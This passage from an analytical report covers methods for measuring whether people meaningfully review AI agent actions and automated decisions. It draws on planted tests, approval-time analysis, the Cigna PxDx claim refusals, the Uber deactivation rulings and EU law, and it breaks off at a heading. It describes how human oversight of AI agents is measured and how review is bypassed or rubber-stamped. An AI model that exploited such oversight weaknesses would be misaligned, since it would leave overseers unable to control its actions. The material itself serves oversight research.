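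If the grading model, like the classifier, tends to treat vague instructions as consent, it will score the resulting damage as requested and leave out the cases that auto mode misses. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can calculate a margin of error. It also doesn't separate actions that a person approved from those that ran under an allow-rule, so the 6.3% may include actions that bypassed review as well as ones that were reviewed poorly.

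The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so self-selection does not affect the experiment's comparison. The production data comes from real use rather than an artificial setting. Both results favour auto mode, and together they are better evidence than either alone, but neither gives the catch rate of people reviewing their own work. An organisation can measure that rate by planting tests in its own prompts.

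### Planted tests at airports and in inboxes

Airport security has used planted tests for years. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screening officers are supposed to identify it. Managers check the results monthly and send anyone below a target score for more training.

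Two problems that GAO found would also affect tests of agent reviewers. First, nearly 14% of airports reported no results from the system in fiscal year 2013, and the TSA, the screening agency, had no process for checking that every airport reported. Second, the TSA adjusts its library of images and may replace an image that officers nearly always catch with a harder one. Scores can then fall even if officers are as good as before, so scores can be compared over time only if part of the test set stays the same.

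The other problem was keeping tests secret. The TSA also runs covert tests in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and officers generally did worse than when local TSA staff ran the tests. The agency first said this was because the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Some airports struggled to find testers the officers wouldn't recognise. The TSA said the difference later shrank, after it gave local managers more feedback on their testing.

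In offices, the most common planted test is a fake phishing email, which imitates an attempt to trick someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a 12-month programme designed to make it harder for employees to warn one another. Each person received at most ten templates, and never the same one twice.

Repeated tests can show whether the same people keep failing, which Anthropic's experiment could not. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing campaigns covering 19,341 university employees. People who clicked the link in one email clicked in the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. The researchers attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between employees, such as technical knowledge or job pressures, rather than to the effect of having clicked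 before. If reviewers of agent actions differ in the same way, an organisation may gain more by changing who reviews the riskiest actions than by reminding everyone to be careful.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets. People missed 7% of targets when they appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. The effect may be larger for even rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-search game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

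Experts doing their normal work show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into a hospital's screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 images in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the researchers argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real.

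People seem to miss rare targets more because they don't expect them than because they can't see them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the effect.

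None of these experiments used permission prompts, and reading a command differs from searching an image. If the effect carries over, the rate of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment may have made it easier for reviewers to catch them than it would be in ordinary work. One prompt in 50 was dangerous, or 2%, and the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

### How many tests to plant

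For a catch rate p measured on n tests, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin is widest when p is 50%. To keep it within ten percentage points in that case, an organisation needs 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1², or about 96 tests. A margin of five points requires about 384 tests.

This calculation treats the tests as independent. If some reviewers are consistently better than others, testing 96 people once each gives a more reliable figure for the whole workforce than testing four people 24 times each. Measuring one person's catch rate takes many more tests than most people would ever receive. A reviewer who catches five out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%, a range too wide to judge their performance.

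The tests also make dangerous-looking prompts more common. Suppose that seven of the invented company's 7,000 monthly prompts are harmful, or 0.1%. Planting 96 tests in one month raises the share of dangerous-looking prompts nearly fifteenfold, to about 1.5%. Spreading the tests over six months keeps the share near 0.3%, but the company then waits half a year for its answer. Evans and colleagues faced the same choice and used a nine-month schedule, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, a change they judged too small to matter.

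### How tests change the reviewer

Planted tests can improve the vigilance they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for two rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%. Most of the gain was for the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets, which rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

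This effect is useful to an organisation but complicates its testing. If most of its planted commands delete files, reviewers may become alert to deletions but no better at noticing a command that sends customer data to an outside server. The test score would then overstate how well they catch other dangerous commands. It helps to vary the planted commands, and to use some kinds only occasionally and report their results separately. The benefit also may not carry over to professional settings. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

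Caruso and colleagues found that giving people feedback after every trial made them more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets, which makes danger seem more common, and recommend doing so. A reviewer who approves a planted command should therefore find out promptly, but a message after every harmless approval would probably do more harm than good.

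Finding out that a mistake had no consequences may also embolden people. In the phishing study by Hydari and colleagues, employees who engaged with the educational page after clicking were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, although some page designs largely removed the problem. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation and conclude that such training had limited value. Planted tests are therefore easier to justify for measuring review than for teaching it.

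### Safeguards and consent

A planted command must be unable to run, whatever the reviewer answers. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text shown to the reviewer. In real work, the reviewer must then see the original request, or approving the fake command could authorise an action nobody has reviewed. The software should also hide any refusal of the fake command from the agent, which might otherwise abandon a sensible plan. Evans and colleagues took similar precautions with planted mammograms. They gave the mammograms fictitious names and numbers, blocked them from official reports, and told any radiologist who tried to file an abnormal result that the case was planted.

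The log needs a label that marks planted tests but is hidden from reviewers, so that analysts can exclude the tests from the recorded review rate and the approval rate. Someone outside the reviewing team should keep the test schedule, given what happened at the airports. Security staff need a way to identify a test quickly, because a reviewer who spots a planted command may report it as an attack.

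Staff can consent to tests without knowing when they will come. A hospital ethics board approved the mammogram study, and all 14 radiologists gave written consent. None reported recognising a planted case during normal work. An employer can tell reviewers in advance that some prompts will be tests, and explain what it will record, who will see individual results and what happens if a reviewer fails.

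Consent means less when someone could lose their job for refusing, so the consequences matter as much as the form. Publishing results only for whole teams would reduce the surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, and a few tests per person are too few to score individuals fairly anyway. Reviewers would also have less reason to warn each other that a test is under way.

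## Insurance claims refused in 1.2 seconds

Planted tests can take months to give a reliable figure, and reviewers have to accept that their employer will sometimes try to fool them. Measuring response times is easier, because many approval systems already record when a request appeared and when someone answered it. An analyst can then look for decisions made too fast for anyone to have read the request. In a well-known case from American health insurance, journalists saw an insurer's own records of how quickly its doctors worked.

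### Signing refusals in batches

In many US states, a health insurer may refuse a claim on medical grounds only after one of its doctors, known as a medical director, has reviewed it. Regulators told the news organisation ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their own expertise. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, also had plan terms under which a medical director decides whether treatment was medically necessary.

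In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna handled some claims much faster. A program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked each bill against a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted as grounds for the billed test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the program flagged the claim, and a medical director electronically signed the refusal, usually in a batch with many others. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

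According to Cigna's internal spreadsheets, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total.

Cost explains much of the arrangement. Ordinarily, a nurse screened a claim and a doctor reviewed it before Cigna refused it. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. PxDx made it cheap to refuse them too. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, its officials estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors to review each refusal. If a proper review took three minutes, for example, 300,000 claims would take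 15,000 hours, or about 46 doctors working full time for two months.

The definitions used for agents fit this case if the in-scope actions are refusals on medical grounds. A doctor signed each refusal, so the recorded review rate would be 100%, with no bypass. Any review gap would come entirely from rubber-stamping.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. Cigna rejected his appeal, but seven months after the blood test, an outside doctor read his records and found the test justified. If 95% of people never appeal, a low number of successful appeals is poor evidence that the original reviews were sound.

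### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Patients have already been treated by then, and Cigna says most owe nothing extra after a refusal. The trade publication Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that, according to Cigna, mismatched claims go to a doctor for individual review, no more than 50 at a time.

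Cigna also reports that it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. Neither figure affects the review gap, because the rules require a doctor to review refusals, not payments.

Cigna was slower to dispute the timing. After the first article, it sent ProPublica four examples of what it considered errors or omissions, but ProPublica's May 2023 account of them includes nothing about the 1.2 seconds. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, Cigna called the figure inaccurate but did not give another. It argued that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a refusal, and that relying on a written policy made them efficient.

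### The lawsuit in California

Two Cigna members sued in July 2023, and others joined them. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He let some of the plaintiffs continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California law, which allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

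Cigna had argued that it followed the plan terms because doctors operated the system. Drozd found that the terms could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. A judge at this stage has to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and the plaintiffs took the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica, so the ruling adds no independent evidence about how long the doctors took.

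Three of the six plaintiffs could not remain in the surviving part of the case because PxDx had not handled their claims. Cigna sends a separate letter after each PxDx refusal, and a company medical officer testified that there were no such letters for these three. An organisation that times its reviewers needs a similar record of which process handled each request, or it will mix quick sign-offs with decisions made another way.

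A fourth plaintiff left in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Later that month, Cigna having by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed that the plaintiffs file their brief for treating the case as a class action by 29 October 2026, with further briefs from both sides until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

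### What an average can establish

PxDx was a program that compared codes with a fixed list, not an AI agent that chose its own actions. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The timing method also works for agents because it measures how long the reviewer takes. In both settings, software displays a proposed decision, a person clicks to confirm it, and the log records the times of the display and the click.

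ProPublica published only the average time and did not explain how Cigna measured it. Still, an average of 1.2 seconds means that at most 8% of the claims could have taken 15 seconds or longer. Even if every other claim took no time, a larger share would have raised the average above 1.2 seconds (8% × 15 seconds = 1.2 seconds).

Within that limit, doctors could have spent about 1.2 seconds on every claim. They could also have signed 98% of claims at the former doctor's speed of 0.2 seconds each and spent 50 seconds on each of the rest, in which case they would have read about 6,000 of the 300,000 claims.

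A high average review time proves much less than a low one. A reviewer who approves 99 requests in one second each and leaves the hundredth open over a 50-minute lunch averages 31 seconds per request, long enough to suggest careful reading if the requests are short.

Whether a short time shows that a review didn't happen also depends on the review that the policy requires. Nobody can examine a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor who has seen the same vitamin D test hundreds of times might be able to compare two familiar codes in about that long. If Cigna's timing records are accurate, doctors could not have done the review that regulators described on nearly all of these claims, though they may have glanced at the codes.

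### The shape of the approval times

A chart of every approval time separates behaviours that an average blends together. If reviewers sometimes read and sometimes don't, the chart should have three parts:

- a narrow spike at one or two seconds, from people who click as soon as the request appears
- a wider hump, from people who read the request before answering
- a long tail of minutes or hours, mostly from people who were away from the screen

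Education researchers use the same idea to find students who aren't trying. On a test that doesn't affect their grades, some students choose an answer before they could have read the question. Wise and Kong (2005) defined "response time effort" as the share of a student's answers that were slower than a threshold set for each question. Applied to reviewers, the measure is:

response time effort = approvals at or above the threshold ÷ all approvals

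A reviewer who takes at least the minimum time on 180 of 200 approvals scores 90%. The score estimates the share of answered requests that the reviewer examined. To estimate the effective review rate, an organisation must multiply the score by the recorded review rate.

### Setting a threshold

The clock should start when the request appears on the reviewer's screen. If it starts when the agent creates the request, time spent in a queue will count as reading time. Even the waiting time that Claude Code's tracing feature records can include time when the user was in another window.

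The length of the request gives a starting point for the threshold:

reading time in seconds = 60 × number of words ÷ words read per minute

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of about 238 words a minute, so a 60-word request typically takes about 15 seconds to read. A review can take less time because many people read faster than average and an experienced reviewer can skip the parts that never change. A cautious threshold might be a third of the typical time, or five seconds. Reading all 60 words in less than that would require a speed of more than 720 words a minute.

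A short command or piece of code can take longer to judge than a long paragraph of prose. An organisation can improve the estimate by timing a few competent reviewers as they carefully read some typical requests.

Comparisons of review times should cover requests of similar length and risk. If one reviewer handles test runs and another handles changes to a customer database, their times will differ even if both are conscientious. Separating familiar requests from new ones also helps.

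With enough data, an analyst can estimate the spike and the hump directly. The usual approach treats the observed times as a mixture of two overlapping distributions:

f(t) = w × f_fast(t) + (1 − w) × f_read(t)

Here f(t) describes how common each approval time t is, f_fast and f_read are the distributions for instant and considered decisions, and w is the share of decisions that were instant. Statistical software finds the value of w and the position and width of each curve that best fit the data. The distribution of approval times has a long right tail, so analysts often fit bell curves to the logarithms of the times. Before fitting, the analyst sets aside very long times, such as those over ten minutes, because they would distort the curve for considered decisions.

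The model also gives the probability that a particular approval was instant, which is w × f_fast(t) ÷ f(t). The time when this probability falls to 50% is a natural threshold. If this threshold is close to the minimum calculated from reading speed, both estimates become more credible. But software will fit two curves even when the data contain only one group, so the analyst should check that two fit clearly better than one. The fast group could also consist of easy requests instead of careless decisions, so the analyst should analyze each kind of request separately.

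### An example with invented times

Suppose four reviewers approve 250 requests each, and all 1,000 requests are about 60 words long and carry similar risk. In the fitted model, 570 approvals belong to a fast group with a median of 1.5 seconds and 380 to a reading group with a median of 20 seconds. The other 50 requests each stay open for more than ten minutes, with an average of 40 minutes. The curves for the fast and reading groups cross at roughly five seconds, which matches the cautious threshold based on reading speed.

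| Reviewer | Under 5 seconds | 5 seconds to 10 minutes | Over 10 minutes | Response time effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 200 | 20 | 88% |
| B | 60 | 170 | 20 | 76% |
| C | 235 | 9 | 6 | 6% |
| D | 244 | 2 | 4 | 2.4% |
| All | 569 | 381 | 50 | 43.1% |

The median approval time is under three seconds, and reviewers answered 57% of the requests in under five. The median gives a better idea of typical behaviour than the average of about 130 seconds, which suggests diligent review. Neither figure shows how much reviewers differ. Two seem to read most requests, and two seem to read almost none.

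The examined share is about 43% if the reviewers read all 50 requests that stayed open, and about 38% if they read none. Since the number they read is unknown, publishing both figures is more honest than choosing one. If only 70% of in-scope actions had reached these reviewers, the effective review rate would be between 27% and 30%.

The threshold strongly affects the result. At one second, only about 12% of approvals would count as too fast, because most instant clicks take slightly longer. At 15 seconds, the figure would be 69%, because it would include about 120 requests that people did read. An organisation that publishes a share of "too fast" approvals also needs to publish the threshold, and ideally the results for a lower and a higher one.

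### Errors in both directions

Some fast approvals are sound. A developer can tell at a glance whether to approve a command that lists the files in a folder, even if the agent attaches a long explanation. Reviewers may also have read the material before the timing began. Someone who has watched an agent work for ten minutes, or has just discussed the plan with it, may already know what it will request next. A request that is repeated after an error also needs less reading.

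An analyst can reduce these errors by setting lower thresholds for simple commands and leaving out repeated requests. Interviews also help. If reviewer D approves routine file changes that a colleague has already checked, the 2.4% reflects a poorly designed policy more than a careless reviewer.

Slow approvals can be just as misleading, since reviewers may be away from the screen or deliberately wait before clicking. Some systems disable the "approve" button for a few seconds to make reviewers read, but a person who isn't reading will click when the button becomes active. The spike in the distribution of approval times then moves to just after the delay. An analyst can still see it there, but a check that flags only approvals faster than a fixed threshold will miss it if the threshold is shorter than the delay.

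Planted tests can check the threshold. If it is low enough, reviewers will refuse almost none of the planted commands they answer faster than the threshold. If they refuse many, the threshold is too high. If they also approve most of the obviously dangerous commands they answer slowly, they weren't reading many of the slow ones either.

### Other signs of rubber-stamping

When a reviewer approves requests in a batch, the log shows many decisions with the same timestamp or only moments apart. The minimum review time should therefore be applied to the whole batch. A typical reader would need more than 12 minutes to read 50 requests of 60 words each, compared with the ten seconds that the former Cigna doctor described. Batch approval can be legitimate if the items are identical, such as the same correction to 50 files, because the reviewer needs to make only one decision. The log should therefore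 identify each batch and show whether the reviewer opened any of its items.

Identical comments are a weaker sign of careless review. A vague refusal letter first made Van Terheyden suspect that nobody had looked closely at his claim. Reviewers who paste the same reason into hundreds of decisions may not be reading the cases, but many organisations tell staff to use standard wording. Comments that don't fit the case are more revealing, such as a note about a database change attached to a request to send an email.

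Some decisions can't be made properly from the summary on the approval screen. If the policy requires the reviewer to inspect a file and the log shows that they never opened it, the approval falls short of the policy, however long the request stayed on the screen. An unopened file is stronger evidence of inadequate review than a short review time, though the reviewer may have seen a copy elsewhere. A log showing that the file was opened doesn't prove that anyone read it.

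An organisation can compare the number of approvals with the hours available, even if it has no times for individual reviews. In the Cigna case, this avoids relying on the disputed 1.2 seconds. According to ProPublica, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had 41 weekdays. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours on each of those days would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Two colleagues refused more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims in two months, which by the same calculation left them at most about 15 and 19 seconds per claim.

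These limits are generous because they assume doctors spent no time on meetings, appeals or other work, but they depend on the counts being right. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the figures were total refusals, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them. The spreadsheets were monthly scorecards of how fast doctors cleared PxDx cases, so Cigna already had the numbers for the same calculation.

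## Uber's deactivated drivers and the law on meaningful review

Cigna's records showed how fast its doctors worked. Uber gave a Dutch court much less evidence of human review when four drivers challenged its decision to close their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found too little evidence of this for three of the drivers. It treated those three closures as decisions made by software alone.

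The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Closing the accounts clearly had such effects, because it ended the drivers' contracts and cut off their income from Uber. The dispute was over whether the decisions were based solely on automated processing.

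### What Uber said its staff did

Uber described a two-stage process, according to *Uber judgment*, a note on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. A program called ERAF first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time, for example, might indicate "cancellation fraud". Two members of Uber's risk team in Kraków then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021) reports that Uber also said the two had to agree.

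A unanimity rule is a safeguard if the two reviewers work independently. If each examines 40% of cases, 64% are examined by at least one of them (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), and a single objection keeps the account open. But if the second reviewer follows the first, only 40% are examined. Either way, the log shows two approvals for each closed account.

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of its review process without proof that anyone had followed it. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, explains that the drivers had not contested the description. The court therefore found that no decision had been fully automated and denied the drivers information about the algorithm.

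### The evidence Uber did not produce

On appeal, the drivers argued that nobody had meaningfully intervened in the decisions to deactivate them. The higher court reversed the finding on human review, as the barrister Turner (2023) notes. Uber's own privacy statement counted against it, since it listed the deactivation of users identified as fraudsters among the company's automated decisions (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). The court also noted that Uber's deactivation messages were very general and mentioned no specific conduct.

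Uber did not explain how its reviewers had influenced the decisions. It also did not make clear their "qualifications and level of knowledge", according to a passage of the judgment quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from the group that brought the case. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

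The court concluded that Uber had not shown the human part to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", and so treated the review as if it had not happened. Later summaries often go further. Eurofound, an EU agency, calls the reviews "only a symbolic act", and ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union, uses similar words. But the court ruled on what Uber had proved, and did not establish how long the Kraków staff spent on each case or what they read, so their effective review rate is still unknown.

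The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed, and the court found this enough to make human intervention plausible. Uber's message to this driver had also described the conduct behind the decision, unlike its messages to the other three. The interview is better evidence than a written protocol because it concerns the particular case. This standard is still fairly easy to meet, since a company can interview someone after it has already decided.

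The court ordered Uber to give the other three drivers meaningful information about the automated decisions. This included the factors considered and their relative weights at an aggregate level, according to the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers and set the penalties due at €584,000, rising by €4,000 a day. ADCU reports that Uber had supplied more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the automated part. Uber maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Personnel Today.

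### A fine for decisions without a reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection regulator imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, for a different failure, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from its French counterpart, CNIL. The regulator found that no human intervened when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. If the regulator is right, these decisions are cases of bypass rather than rubber-stamping.

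Uber disputes part of this. It said it had never automated permanent deactivations and had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Toby Sterling of Reuters. That number is a poor measure of the scale of the whole case, because the case covers events from 2018 to 2022 and includes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human review, according to a Reuters extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

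### Authority, competence and information

Article 22 does not define human involvement. The usual test comes from guidelines that EU data-protection regulators finalised in 2018. As Metikoš summarises them, involvement must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The regulators also tell organisations that, when they assess the risks of their data processing, they should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

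Authority, competence and information make a proper review possible, but a reviewer who has all three can still click through a case without reading it. The guidelines' reference to actual influence is closer to what the effective review rate measures. However, Article 22 protects each person individually, so the invented company's effective review rate of 28% would be no defence against a claim from someone in the other 72%.

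The article permits fully automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. The organisation then needs to measure how many people ask for a human review and how many get one that could change the result.

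The exceptions matter most for decisions too numerous to review in advance, such as trip offers, because no company could have two employees study every trip before offering it to a driver. A 2026 class-action claim published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates trips without human intervention, and that no exception applies.

Many agent actions, such as deleting a file, fall outside Article 22 because they are not normally decisions about a person. Refusing a loan or closing a worker's account is such a decision. An organisation using agents for both kinds of work may need to prove that a human reviewed a loan refusal, but not that anyone reviewed a far more destructive database command.

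The Amsterdam ruling also gives companies an incentive to claim that a person was involved. The court read the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions as covering only fully automated ones, so a company that can show meaningful human review no longer has to explain its algorithm under that provision. This encourages companies to review decisions properly, but also to fake review convincingly. Metikoš criticises the court's reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's regulator took a broader view in 2020.

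### When a score becomes the decision

Companies can also divide a decision between them, so that one calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. An applicant with a poor score had asked how SCHUFA calculated it. SCHUFA gave only basic information, citing commercial secrecy, and argued that the lender made the decision.

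The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. According to Biber, Advocate General Pikamäe had earlier advised the Court that a bank's own step can become purely formal when the score largely settles the outcome. A narrower interpretation would have left a gap in legal protection, because the lender may not know how the score works and the agency could deny having decided anything.

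The phrase "almost all cases" is the closest this case law comes to a number. The Court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show how much the lender relied on it. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have followed the scores automatically, or they may have checked each applicant's debts and reached the same conclusion.

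UK law used essentially the same test as Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Act also permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. People can still obtain human intervention in a significant decision and contest it. Worker Info Exchange warned in 2023 that an earlier reform bill would strip workers of the protections the drivers had just used.

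The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. It also protects the people who oversee automated systems from being dismissed or disciplined for doing that job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment and decisions to fire someone. Ordinary coding agents aren't included. Even a program like ERAF might fall outside the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

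Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. They must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
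- intervene or stop the system safely

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and follow the provider's instructions. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that organisations can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Logs kept only for that minimum may be deleted before a dispute is settled. In the Amsterdam case, one email from Uber was dated 4 August 2020, 32 months before the appeal ruling.

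The Act's general rule on logs doesn't require them to record who reviewed an output, what they saw or how long they took. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, and the system's log must identify both people. This amounts to a required review rate of 100% for a narrow class of actions.

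For other high-risk systems, the Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It sets no minimum for the share of outputs people must review, the time they spend on each review or the share of errors they must catch. A deployer could therefore have well-trained staff review only a sample. Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter about coverage because it requires meaningful human involvement in every decision within its scope, unless an exception applies. But it also does not specify how much scrutiny is enough.

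The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay would not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

### Turning the legal tests into measurements

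An organisation can still collect evidence on each part of the legal tests. A reviewer needs time to consider all the relevant data, although the texts do not list time as a separate requirement.

| Legal test | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the result | Override rate: cases in which the reviewer departs from the software's proposal ÷ cases reviewed | Accurate software leaves little to override |
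| Access to evidence | Share of decisions in which the reviewer opened the underlying records, and share in which the affected person was heard first | A reviewer can open a file without reading it |
| Enough time | Reviewers' available hours ÷ cases, compared with the time a careful review takes | A monthly average hides rushed days |
| Power to refuse | Share of refusals that took effect without a manager reversing them | Staff who expect a reversal may stop refusing |

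The override rate, like the approval rate for permission prompts, means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. A high rate can mean that reviewers are overriding correct decisions. If experts re-examine a random sample of fraud flags and find that only 1% are mistaken, an override rate of 2% means that at least half the overrides are errors.

An experiment can test more directly whether reviewers rely heavily on the software. In an invented example, a company gives reviewers the full evidence from 200 closed cases but hides the fraud flag in a random half. Reviewers vote to close 96 of the 100 accounts when they see the flag and 60 when they do not. The flag raises the closure rate by 36 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ten points. If reviewers had closed 96 accounts in both groups, the flag would have had little effect.

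That second result would not prove careful review, because the reviewers might assume that any driver whose file reaches them is guilty. Adding files from drivers with clean records would expose that assumption. Reviewers who know they are in a study may also read more carefully than they do when facing a long queue. If so, the experiment would understate how much they normally rely on the flag.

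Refusals need a similar check. If reviewers refuse 50 proposals in a year and managers reverse 45 of them, the reviewers have little authority, whatever their job description says. Some reversals may be correct, so an independent person should check a sample. An organisation should also check what happens when no reviewer responds. If an account closes automatically after 24 hours, a reviewer who needs more time cannot in practice prevent it.

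With records like these, Uber could have told the court how many flagged accounts its staff had kept open and how often they had spoken to a driver first. Those totals would have made its description of the process more credible, but they couldn't have shown what happened to a particular driver. Uber needed a case file for that, showing which evidence the two employees had examined and why they agreed with the software.

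### Can a duty to review do harm?

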